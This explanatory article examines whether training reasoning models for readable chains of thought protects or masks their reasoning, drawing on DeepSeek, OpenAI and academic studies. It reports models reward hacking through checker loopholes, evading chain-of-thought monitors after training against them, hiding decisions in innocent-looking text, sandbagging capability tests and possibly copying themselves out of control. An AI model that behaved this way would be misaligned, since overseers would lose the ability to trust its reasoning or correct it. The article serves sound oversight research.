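# Does training AI models to reason in readable language protect or mask their reasoning?

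## Readable reasoning and two views of training for it

A chain of thought, or trace, is the text that a language model writes before it answers or acts. Asked for the product of 17 and 24, a model might write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, then answer 408. Users first got models to write such text by prompting them with an instruction like "think step by step". Reasoning models write it by default because of their training. The first was o1, and OpenAI's announcement of it, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), credits reinforcement learning with teaching the model to use its chain of thought productively.

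Overseers read these traces for signs of cheating, sabotage or deceit. Developers train models to keep the traces fluent, orderly and in a single language, and researchers disagree about whether this helps the overseers. On the protecting view, such training keeps reasoning open to inspection. On the masking view, it teaches models to write presentable text that no longer matches the computation behind the answer.

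### How training on final answers shapes the trace

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. In its outcome-based form the score depends on the final answer alone. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe an unusually pure case: R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this way with no worked examples to imitate first. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, each a trace followed by an answer, and a rule checked the answers. The score r of each attempt then became an "advantage":

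A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the 16 scores. Training makes every token (a word or part of a word) more likely if its attempt has a positive advantage and less likely if its attempt has a negative one. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, with a score of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a right attempt's trace gets the same +1.73, whether it is part of the decisive step, a pointless detour or a sentence that slipped into Chinese. The only other reward was for format, mainly for putting the working between two tags.

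R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its traces grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. They were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, compares a trace under this regime to activations, the numbers inside the network. Training shapes both only through what they contribute to a rewarded answer, so a trace can contain things that training would punish in an answer, such as a plan to cheat. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) makes the same point by comparing the trace to a private workspace. When an ordinary chatbot is told to think step by step, its reasoning is less candid because it faces the same pressure to look helpful and harmless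 as everything else the chatbot writes.

### Why overseers read it

The practical case for readable reasoning is that some work is too long and difficult for people to check directly. OpenAI noted in a 2025 post that a person cannot realistically review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a more skilled programmer. A monitor, meaning a person or a second model that looks for a particular behaviour, has an easier job if it can read a trace containing the words "Let's hack", and Korbak and colleagues report that traces of misbehaving models often contain such remarks. In OpenAI's suite of 13 evaluations, monitors that read the trace did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. The monitors that read the trace did poorly on one test of sycophancy, where a model bends its judgement to please the user.

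Monitoring a model's written reasoning can work partly because of the model's architecture. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which information passes up through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a token. A result from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only through a written token, so a computation with enough sequential steps has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. Models also tend to write out reasoning that they could have done without writing, though Korbak and colleagues consider this habit a less robust basis for monitoring.

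They derive what they call the externalized reasoning property from this. The property is that a transformer must use its trace as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand the trace by default. Only the first part follows from the architecture, because nothing in a transformer prevents its tokens from acquiring private meanings. The second part rests on experience so far and on the fact that a model learns human language before anything else. The argument over readability pressure is about how to keep the second part true.

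### Readability, monitorability and faithfulness

Readability, which papers often call legibility, is how easily an unaided person can follow a model's reasoning trace. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given behaviour from what the model writes. Faithfulness is how far the trace reflects what actually caused the answer. A reader can judge readability from the text alone. Monitorability also depends on the behaviour and the monitor. Faithfulness depends on the model's underlying computation, which nobody can yet observe directly.

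A readable trace can leave out information that influenced the model's answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) compared how often models correctly diagnosed difficult medical cases with and without a given fact about the patient. If a model succeeds in 50% of attempts with the fact and 40% without it, the fact influenced at least a fifth of the successes, since (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.2. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct responses, but the traces almost never mentioned that influence.

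Bürger and colleagues counted only cases where the model, made to answer without a trace, gave the diagnosis less than 1% of the time. This rules out the explanation that the model already had its answer and didn't need the trace. They suggest that the model may use the trace for part of the task, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, while something else influences the answer in a single step that the trace doesn't show. They also expect monitoring to become effective again where the behaviour of interest itself needs many consecutive steps.

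In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score readability and content separately, each from 0 to 4. "Legibility" is whether the user can follow the trace in the language of the question, and "coverage" is whether the trace contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. When they deleted paragraphs from good traces, coverage fell, but the legibility of what remained often did not. On their scale, a trace in a language other than the question's can score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. An AI monitor that reads both English and Chinese presumably loses little when a trace switches between them, so rewarding a model for sticking to one language may help the human reader more than the monitor.

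Monitorability and faithfulness can also diverge. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a jury of three models to grade analyses of security flaws in code. Although the jury saw the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer, it matched the human labels only 42% of the time for one model, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 53%. Yet there was some evidence that the reasoning in those traces had a basis inside the model. Suppressing an internal direction associated with one of the stated steps changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. The margin is thin, but it shows why a monitor's failure is poor evidence that a trace is unfaithful. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*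 (2026) reports that rewarding shorter traces mostly lowered faithfulness, measured by whether a trace predicts the model's answers to related questions, but mostly preserved monitorability.

Faithfulness and legibility can still be related. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for faithfulness alone raised legibility scores by an average of 1.5 points. This gives some support to the view that training for readability protects reasoning, but it is limited evidence because developers mostly do the reverse. They train for readability and hope that faithfulness improves too.

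### Where readability pressure comes from

Readability pressure is any part of training that favours reasoning traces that are fluent, orderly or in one language. It has at least five sources, which affect the model at different points.

Before anyone trains a model to reason, pretraining sets all of its weights by teaching it to predict the next token of web pages and books. Its reasoning traces therefore start from human prose. Pretraining favors human language in general rather than any single language. DeepSeek's researchers suspect that R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English because its pretraining data was mostly in those two languages.

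Fine-tuning on tidy traces also adjusts the weights by imitation, but here the model imitates the wording of the trace itself. For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's working in a natural, conversational style. A second model then rewrote more of it the same way, and people checked the results. In a later round, DeepSeek discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks and kept about 600,000 reasoning samples. From the rewritten examples, R1 learned to imitate a tidy version of the working rather than the messier original that a model had used to reach the answer.

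A penalty for drifting from a reference model acts on output probabilities, in trace and answer alike. DeepSeek computes it from the probability π_ref that the reference model gives to a piece of text and the probability π_θ that the model in training gives it:

D = π_ref/π_θ − log(π_ref/π_θ) − 1

The penalty is zero when the model and the reference model give a text the same probability. If training has made some text ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, D comes to 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4, which DeepSeek multiplies by 0.001 before subtracting it from the objective. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty slows drift but doesn't cap it. *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, describes dropping the penalty because the model diverges substantially anyway.

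A language consistency reward evaluates the finished text and adds a single number to the score. DeepSeek used the share of words in the target language. Mistral strips out formulas and code, runs a language classifier on the question, the reasoning trace and the answer, and adds 0.1 if all three match, compared with 1.0 for a correct, well-formatted answer. Such rewards remain common. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) lists several, including one for a medical model that weights language consistency at 0.30 and correctness at 0.65. That reward checks the language of the final answer, so a reward described as "language consistency" may not apply to the trace.

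Graders are models or people that score a whole response. If a grader sees the trace, training on its score directly affects the trace. DeepSeek's safety grader read the reasoning, while its helpfulness grader saw only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders accidentally had access to traces in some of the training of recent OpenAI and Anthropic models. A grader that sees only the answer can still affect the trace somewhat, because the same weights produce both the trace and the answer.

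In the two cases with the fullest public accounts, the motive was the user's comfort. Mistral's unconstrained models produced coherent text that mixed English, Chinese and Russian, which the company called "undesirable from a user perspective". DeepSeek describes its motive for rewriting the traces as "primarily product-driven", and concedes that the first-person style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. OpenAI took the opposite position in 2024. It said that monitoring requires keeping user preferences out of the training of the trace, and gave this as one reason for hiding raw traces from users, in a passage quoted in Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

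### The protecting view

The case for readability pressure is that a model's reasoning can become hard to follow without it. A reward on final answers does not depend on whether anyone can follow the reasoning, so small changes in usage can accumulate uncorrected over a long training run. OpenAI's model o3 came to write strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning requires being able to interpret it, so on this view, modest, steady pressure toward ordinary language keeps such monitoring possible.

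Hard tasks already force the model to compute through its text, and pretraining has already attached human meanings to the words. To keep the reasoning honest, readability pressure only has to keep the text near that starting point, where the easiest way to carry an intermediate result is to state it. Writing fluent text that hides the real reasoning would take skill. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents evidence that current models are bad at shaping their own traces on request, and treats this as reassuring for oversight.

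If the protecting view is right, removing the training pressure for readable reasoning should make monitors worse at catching misbehaviour, and adding it should leave them at least as good as before. The model should also still need the readable trace to reach its answer, so damaging a step in the text should damage the answer.

### The masking view

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues put the opposing case most forcefully in *Position* (2025). Every pressure in the list above imitates or scores text, and none inspects the computation. Training on answers selects for text that helps the model, which may have no meaning that a person would recognise. Pushing that text to look like human reasoning then adds a style that inspires trust, which they call "dangerous". In a user study they cite, showing people the trace or a summary of it made them more likely to accept wrong answers. *Beyond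 Semantics* (2025) argues that readable meaning in a trace may be a coincidence of the training data, so relying on it for safety monitoring is unwise.

In their most striking experiment, they trained some transformers on maze problems with the search steps of a standard path-finding algorithm, and others on maze problems with search steps taken from different mazes. The second group solved mazes about as well as the first, or better. This shows that a trace can help a model without being a valid derivation. It shows less about reasoning models, because these transformers learned from mazes and search steps, not from human language that would give their tokens ordinary meanings.

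Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that cleaning up R1-Zero's traces lowered accuracy with no measured gain in the traces' validity. In DeepSeek's own figures, the drop in accuracy was temporary. The AIME score fell from 77.9% to 59.0% after the first round of training on tidy examples, but the finished R1 scored 79.8%. Other training came in between, so the recovery does not prove that the cleanup did no lasting harm to accuracy.

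A smaller case fits the masking view rather well. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes models that had to reason in a target language and satisfy a stronger model's judgement of the reasoning. The models kept relying on English and Chinese, and added just enough of the target language to pass the detector. They could do this because the reward measured a surface feature of the reasoning. Any reader would have noticed the resulting jumble, but people who hold the masking view worry that models could do the same thing less noticeably.

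On this view, training for readability should make traces more readable while detection of misbehaviour stays flat or falls. Models should often give right answers after traces that do not support them, and altering a trace's content should often leave the answer unchanged. The overseer would also be worse off than if the traces had simply drifted into gibberish, because a reader who sees gibberish at least knows that something is missing.

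### Both dangers in one paper

Korbak and colleagues are often cited for the view that training for readable language protects reasoning, but their paper describes dangers on both sides. As developers scale up training on outcomes, traces may drift away from legible English. Supervising the trace directly, for instance to make it shorter, inoffensive or "adhere to a certain style", might make it reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. The paper also raises concerns about architectures that reason without words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a later talk by Korbak, described the danger of direct supervision as optimising chains of thought "to look nice", and cited evidence that using a monitor as a reward during training compromises the monitor. The natural remedy for drift, a reward for readable style, is itself a mild form of direct supervision. People who hold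 either view can therefore agree on the mechanisms and still disagree about which is stronger, with how much training and on which tasks.

It is still unclear how much drift there is to remedy. OpenAI found that monitorability rose early in two of its large training runs and then changed little. But these are only two runs at one company, and OpenAI acknowledges that much larger runs could turn out differently.

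Readable traces in released models don't settle the question either. In the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant takes tidy English as a reason to suspect that a developer has put pressure on the trace. Another replies that nearly every model family except OpenAI's writes fairly legibly, and thinks a good starting point before reinforcement learning may be enough to explain it. The first participant attributes much of the repetitive gibberish in o3's traces to later safety training that acted directly on the trace. If that is right, pressure on the trace made it less readable. The second reasonably asks what observation would count against the suspicion if any legible model might have had undisclosed help. There may be no such observation while developers keep their training recipes private.

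## What a reward for readability can and cannot constrain

Let X be the prompt, Z the trace and O the output (the model's final answer or action). *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation and adds Y for the property an overseer wants to detect, such as whether a piece of code cheats its tests. The model first writes a trace with probability π(Z | X), then produces an output with probability π(O | X, Z).

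A readability reward R scores the trace. On a given prompt, the model's average reward is

E[R] = Σ_Z π(Z | X) · R(Z)

The sum runs over every trace the model might write and does not include π(O | X, Z). Training on R changes which traces the model writes, but gives no direct signal about what the model should do after writing them. Because the same weights produce both the trace and the output, the outputs may also shift, but R does not favour a shift towards honesty. A reward like Mistral's, which also checks the language of the answer, does not constrain the link between trace and answer either.

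Suppose a model facing a coding task writes "I will write a general function" in half its runs and "I will return the values the tests expect" in the other half. If it always does what it wrote, an overseer who judges by the trace is always right about whether it cheats. Another model could write the same two sentences equally often, but cheat after the first and write a general function after the second. The same overseer would always be wrong about this model, even though it earns the same readability reward and cheats just as often.

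Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe the general problem. A model's overall behaviour is an average over its traces:

π(O | X) = E_Z[π(O | X, Z)]

If a developer holds only this average steady, the model can still change which outputs follow from each trace, and so develop a private code. To prevent this, the paper's method, which trains models to write more informative traces, also penalises changes in π(O | X, Z).

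### How much a trace reveals about the output

Conditional mutual information measures how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output, for someone who already knows the prompt and how the model tends to respond to it:

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0.

A model might cheat in half its runs on some prompt and get full marks for readability on every trace. Before anyone reads a trace, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the model will cheat. If the trace always reveals which it did, no uncertainty remains, so the trace carries 1 bit. If the trace correctly indicates which it did in 90% of runs, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the trace carries about 0.53 bits. If the wording is the same whether or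 not the model cheats, the trace carries 0 bits. The best possible monitor would be right in 100%, 90% and 50% of runs respectively, but the readability reward would be the same in all three cases.

Anwar and colleagues prove that seeing the trace as well as the prompt can raise a monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)), with the information measured in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). The bound is loose when traces are informative. In the example, the trace carries 0.53 bits, which gives a bound of 86 percentage points, but the real gain is 40. The bound is more useful when the trace carries little information. A trace with 0.01 bits about cheating can raise accuracy by at most about 12 points.

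A high score doesn't guarantee a useful trace, though. The model that swaps its two sentences gets a full bit, because anyone who knew about the swap could predict its behaviour perfectly. A trace can also be informative about the wrong thing. If it always reveals whether the code will use a loop or recursion, and the model cheats equally often with both, it carries 1 bit about the output and none about cheating. Anwar and colleagues write this as

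I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

where the last term covers everything the trace reveals about the output apart from the property of interest.

They also distinguish two errors a real monitor can make. The first, which they call the information gap, is being wrong about which outputs follow from which traces, as an English reader would be with the swapped sentences. Using the model as its own monitor removes this gap. The second, elicitation error, is predicting the output correctly but misjudging whether it counts as cheating. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now, because current models are poor at hiding reasoning in innocent-looking text.

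Mutual information can also understate how much an overseer would learn from a trace. If a model cheats on every run of a prompt, H(O | X) is zero, so the trace carries 0 bits about O even if the model states its plan there. An overseer who has never seen the model handle that prompt would still learn a great deal from reading the plan. Mutual information is better for working out what a reward leaves unconstrained than for grading oversight in practice.

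In experiments, models have produced reasoning that is readable but not very informative. Anwar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Alibaba's small Qwen models on three tasks with a known loophole. In the mathematics task, the automatic checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. Rewarded only for passing the checker, the model learned to write what looked like genuine working, including correct intermediate steps, and then give an answer that used the loophole. On Emmons and colleagues' 0-to-4 scales, average legibility on the three tasks was between 3.97 and 4, while coverage was 0.81 for coding, 2.13 for mathematics and 0.98 for translating theorems into a proof language.

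Those runs did not reward readability, and the researchers nudged the coding and mathematics models towards the loophole, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. It does show that a trace can get a near-perfect legibility score and still lack most of the reasoning.

### The best case for protection

A readable trace is much more likely to be informative if the model can't reach its output without writing the steps down. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a transformer to a person solving a problem at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. The person can do some work in their head before each reset, but has to write down anything they will need later.

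Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify how much a model can compute between words. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of basic operations that doesn't pass through anything a person can interpret. Each operation in the chain needs the result of the one before, so operations that can run at the same time count as one step. Multiplying a thousand pairs of numbers has a depth of 1, and adding up a thousand numbers has a depth of about 10, since a machine can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on.

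For the smallest model in their main calculation, Google's Gemma 3 1B, the depth is at most

4370 + 8 · log₂ T

where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens this comes to 4,490, and doubling the text adds only 8. The 27B version, with about 27 times as many parameters, has a limit of 11,662, or 2.6 times as much. Bigger models of this kind can do far more work in parallel, but the number of steps they can take in sequence without writing grows slowly.

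These figures assume that each written token is interpretable. If the tokens have private meanings, the hidden chain continues from one token to the next, and its depth grows roughly in proportion to the length of the trace. For Gemma 3 1B, a trace of 1,000 opaque tokens would raise the limit on this depth from about 4,500 to about 4.5 million. The view that training for readability protects reasoning therefore depends heavily on words keeping their ordinary meanings.

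A reward for readability doesn't create a model's need to write out its reasoning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of opaque serial depth, a measure of how much sequential computation a model can do without writing out intermediate steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning leaves this version of the measure unchanged, even when the training makes the reasoning traces illegible. Designs that reason in internal numbers instead of text can greatly increase it.

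One weakness is that the depth is measured in elementary operations such as additions, and nobody knows how many of these a step of planning takes. So the figures show that a limit exists, but not which tasks exceed it.

### Testing whether models can hide necessary reasoning

The experiments most often cited for this argument are in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues. They distinguish traces that are part of the computation from traces that rationalise an answer the model could have reached without them. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the team chose tasks that a model could do well only with a trace, then checked whether it could still do them while evading a monitor.

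*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes experiments that gave models more and more help in evading a monitor. Researchers explained how the monitoring worked, suggested specific ways to hide the reasoning, and gave the models unmonitored space to plan an encoding. They also used an automated search for better evasion strategies, and finally trained models against the monitor with reinforcement learning. Specific written plans had some success, the automated search did better than those written by humans, and enough reinforcement learning produced complete evasion.

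Models that haven't been trained to hide things seem to have difficulty keeping necessary steps out of the text, which is good evidence for the protecting view. But needing to write out those steps guarantees only that the text contains something useful, and sustained training to evade the monitor can make it unrecognisable to the monitor. Anwar and colleagues make the same point formally: if a task requires the trace, I(O; Z | X) must be above zero, but I(Y; Z | X) need not be. However, the reinforcement learning in these experiments rewarded evasion itself. A reward for plain English is a different and much weaker pressure, so the result doesn't show that readability training has the same effect.

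Emmons and colleagues scored ordinary traces from five reasoning models that had answered difficult benchmark questions correctly. Every model averaged at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage. The contrast with Anwar's small loophole-trained models is roughly what we would expect if task difficulty keeps readable traces informative, but the models and training also differed.

### Where the argument stops applying

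**Easy tasks.** When a model can get the answer without its reasoning trace, the steps in the trace may not have produced it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took traces by Google's Gemma 2 9B that led to correct answers and put an error into one step of each. They then deleted everything after the error and made the model continue. On school-level arithmetic problems, where the model normally got 86.5% right, the error led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time. It did so 22.3% of the time on general-knowledge exam questions (74.8% normally right) and 40.9% of the time on a set of harder reasoning tasks (57.9% normally right).

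Differences in the errors between datasets don't explain the trend. When only numbers were changed, the rate still rose about sixteenfold, to 64.5%, from the school problems to a harder set of arithmetic problems. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the model may have noticed the error and fixed it, which requires using the text, or ignored the error, perhaps without using the text. Jia and Mu used a model to sort these two cases, and the split depended heavily on how they worded its instructions.

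In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict the model's final answer partway through its trace. They compared the probe with a monitor that read the same portion of the text. On exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe was accurate almost from the beginning, long before the monitor could predict the answer. On graduate-level science questions, the two improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the difference between their rates was still about half as large as on the recall questions. So on an easy question, a readable trace may show a model apparently weighing options after it has settled on an answer.

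A model can decide to do something wrong with little reasoning, even during a hard task. For example, it may need many steps to write a large program but almost none to decide to leave out a security check. Korbak and colleagues think that harms such as sabotage, or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably do need extended reasoning. They leave open whether the most serious harms generally do, especially as people routinely trust models with high-stakes work. Bürger and colleagues' medical cases give a milder example, in which the patient's sex had an influence that the model didn't mention.

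The architecture helps somewhat even here, because only the tokens carry over from one step to the next. Two runs with exactly the same prompt and trace therefore have the same output probabilities. If a model adopts a plan partway through some runs and not others, and the plan affects what it does later, the text must differ somewhere. But the difference might be a word with no obvious connection to the plan. And if the plan follows from the prompt, the model can recompute it at every token without writing it down.

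As models improve, more tasks become easy for them. Boppana and colleagues found that, on the same exam questions, probes could predict larger models' answers earlier in the trace. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) resampled the rest of a response from many points in its trace. The share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 25% for the 1.7B version of Qwen3 to 39% for the 8B version. This is limited evidence that the larger model relies less on its trace, because the resampled responses still included the rest of a trace, and a model can be almost certain to reach the right answer but still need to write out the steps.

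Korbak and colleagues add that more capable models may realise that someone is reading their traces and hide their reasoning on purpose. Schulz would address this by testing what a model can do without written steps and relying on monitoring only for harms that require more than this unwritten capability. The test can underestimate that capability because a model might underperform deliberately. Some models also do better with a run of meaningless filler tokens, which gives them room for extra parallel computation.

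### The best case for masking

Suppose outcome training has produced messy reasoning traces that lead to correct answers, and a developer adds a reward for readability. The model could earn that reward by putting its actual reasoning into plain English, or through any other change that makes the text presentable and keeps the answers intact. Both get the same score, so training can succeed by changing the text without changing the computation.

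Levy and colleagues argue that tokens work as stored state for the model, and that the model doesn't have to use that state the way a reader would interpret it. Their example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each entry depends on all the earlier ones. The program could add ten to every number it stores and subtract ten whenever it reads one back. It would then store 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which is just as tidy and useful to the program, but would mislead a reader who took it at face value. Even the ordinary list omits the multiplications used to calculate later entries from earlier ones.

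A reward for plain English seems to give a language model no reason to adopt such a code. The model already learned the words' ordinary meanings in pretraining. To use a code, it would have to learn to encode and decode together, since either is useless alone, and doing so would not increase the reward.

Training for readability could more plausibly mask reasoning without the model learning a code. Suppose the original, messy trace contained one odd phrase in runs where the model went on to cheat and a different odd phrase in runs where it didn't. If training for fluency replaces both with "Let me check this solution," the trace becomes more readable but no longer shows whether the model will cheat. If later steps depended on that distinction, losing it would make the answers worse, and the reward for correctness would discourage the change. But if deciding to cheat takes little computation,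 the model can decide as it writes the answer, and nothing in the reward discourages the change. The argument from serial computation is weakest for such brief decisions, so they are the strongest case for the masking view.

Careful reading may not reveal the loss. Du and colleagues describe a model that, while working on a geometry problem, wrote twice in very similar words that it might have made an error. One of these sentences left its chance of reaching its final answer unchanged, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. When the researchers asked other models to identify the influential steps from the text, even the best scored far below the limit set by noise in the measurements. Models trained for the task did better, but still struggled when the final answer was correct.

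### Rewards on form and rewards on content

A model's incentive to write misleading text depends on what the reward measures. A reward measures only form if the model could always state truthfully what it is doing and still get full marks. Otherwise, some truthful statements would lower its score, and the reward at least partly measures content.

DeepSeek's language consistency reward depends on the language of a reasoning trace, not its content. "I will return the values the tests expect" and "I will write a general function" are both in English, so they score the same. With weights like Mistral's, a cheating run that passes its tests gets 1.0 for the answer and 0.1 for consistent language, whether or not the trace reveals the cheating. If every attempt at a problem scores 1.1, each score equals the mean, so every attempt has zero advantage and training favours neither revealing the cheating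 nor hiding it.

If admitting to cheating also carries a penalty of 0.5, and half the attempts admit it, those attempts receive a reward of 0.6 and the others still receive 1.1. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so attempts that admit cheating get an advantage of −1 and those that conceal it get +1. Training now makes concealment more likely, even though the reward for the cheating itself hasn't changed.

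Some of the direct supervision that Korbak and colleagues warn about constrains content, such as a ban on offensive material, but a required style can constrain form alone. Rewards for brevity are harder to classify, because they score only length but can make a model leave out true and useful statements. Schulz similarly groups DeepSeek's language reward with a proposal to penalise steps that don't follow logically from earlier ones. Schulz expects such training to correct visible drift but to increase the pressure to hide dangerous thoughts in innocent text. That seems right for the logic penalty but much less so for the language reward, which doesn't penalise a dangerous thought written in good English.

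Rewarding the form of a trace can still make a problem harder to notice. Schulz points out that the penalty for drifting from a reference model might favour hidden meanings, because the model would not be penalised for using conventional wording to mean something different. The same reasoning applies to a language reward. If some other pressure pushes the meaning of the trace away from ordinary usage, a reward for fluent English removes the strange vocabulary that would have alerted a reader.

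A grader that looks for "clear, sensible reasoning" is partly judging content. "The tests only check two inputs, so I'll return those two values" is clear, but a grader may well rate it as not sensible. The same goes for an honest "I'm guessing B" or "the user seems to want B". A model can score better by writing a respectable derivation of B instead. The more often the grader would mark down the model's real reasons, the more this reward resembles a penalty for admitting them.

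Careful instructions can reduce the problem. Emmons and colleagues instruct the grader to ignore whether the reasoning is correct, and their coverage scale gives full marks to a trace in which the model openly admits to guessing at random on a multiple-choice question. They meant these scales for evaluation, and even in that use the grader took legibility marks off some traces for being "repetitive and circular". If the model's reasoning really was circular, those traces recorded it accurately, and training on the score would teach the model to leave the repetition out. A developer could check a grader for this before using it in training by comparing its scores for pairs of equally fluent traces that differ only in whether the model admits to a shortcut, a guess or a period of confusion.

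## Tests that could tell the two views apart

The two views make different predictions about detection and about whether the model uses its written reasoning. The two predictions need separate measures, because a reasoning trace can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Rating the text

The easiest measure to run is a grade from a capable language model. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed 0-to-4 scales on which the grader scores each trace separately for legibility and coverage. The researchers average each score over many hard questions, counting only those the model answered correctly. A model that fails a hard question often writes confused text, so including failures would make the scores partly a measure of its ability.

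The grader's instructions include examples about a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A trace that cites the Pythagorean theorem and works through the arithmetic to 5 gets full marks for both legibility and coverage. The trace "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it doesn't explain where the 25 comes from. A whimsical trace in which the same numbers appear as the shapes of clouds gets 2 for each.

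In another example, the model correctly derives 5 in its trace, then rejects it in favour of 2.92, which it gets from an invented law of triangles. It still answers 5. This trace also gets full marks, because it contains the reasoning for the right answer and neither scale measures whether the trace's conclusion matches the answer.

So a high score means a reader could get from the question to the answer by following the trace, but the model may have got there another way. Hard questions make it less likely that the model worked out the derivation after reaching its answer, but they don't rule it out. Emmons and colleagues meant the scales to track models' default behaviour and recommend separate tests for deliberate evasion. They also advise developers not to train on the scores, since a measure tends to become less reliable once it is a target.

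### Testing whether a weaker model can use the trace

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measure legibility with a practical test instead of a grader's opinion. They take a trace that led a strong model to the right answer, cut it off partway and have a much weaker model continue it. They repeat this with longer and longer openings and record whether the weaker model gets the answer right.

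Their main score, first-order transfer utility, is the weaker model's average accuracy over all the cut points:

FOTU = (1/N) Σ_x μ(x)

Here μ(x) is accuracy after the first x% of the trace and N is the number of cut points. If accuracy at five cut points is 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, the score is 60%. If accuracy is 10% at the first four cut points and 100% at the last, the score is 28%.

A trace could do well on this score by revealing the answer in its first line. A companion score, second-order transfer utility, uses entropy to measure how evenly the weaker model's first successes are spread over the cut points. It is 0 if they all come at the same point and 1 if they are spread perfectly evenly. Roytburg and colleagues also recalculated the main score after excluding openings that already contained the answer, and the ranking of their 12 reasoning models stayed similar, with an average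 correlation of 0.84.

Transfer utility measures how much a trace helps a reader other than the model that wrote it. A trace containing a textbook method would help a weaker model even if the strong model never used that method, and a correct but advanced step might not help the weaker model at all. A reader who can use a trace to finish a mathematics problem also may not be able to tell whether the model that wrote it is cheating.

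### Measuring detection

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's suite of 13 evaluations, measure detection directly. Their score is called g-mean²:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of runs with the behaviour that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of runs without the behaviour that it does not flag. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor that flags 80% of cheating runs and clears 95% of honest ones scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags every run scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25 on average.

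Many other scores change with how common the behaviour is, including F1, a standard measure of classifiers. A monitor with a TPR and TNR of 99% has an F1 of 0.99 if half the runs involve cheating. If only 1% do, the monitor raises as many false alarms as correct ones, and its F1 falls to about 0.66. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases. This matters when comparing training methods, because readability pressure might change how often a model cheats as well as how openly it does so.

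To calculate these rates, researchers need to know what really happened in each run without relying on the trace. OpenAI's suite has three types of evaluation for this:

- Outcome-property evaluations take the label from what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated. Labels are less clear when a model attempts sabotage and fails, because a monitor that notices the attempt may get a false alarm counted against it.
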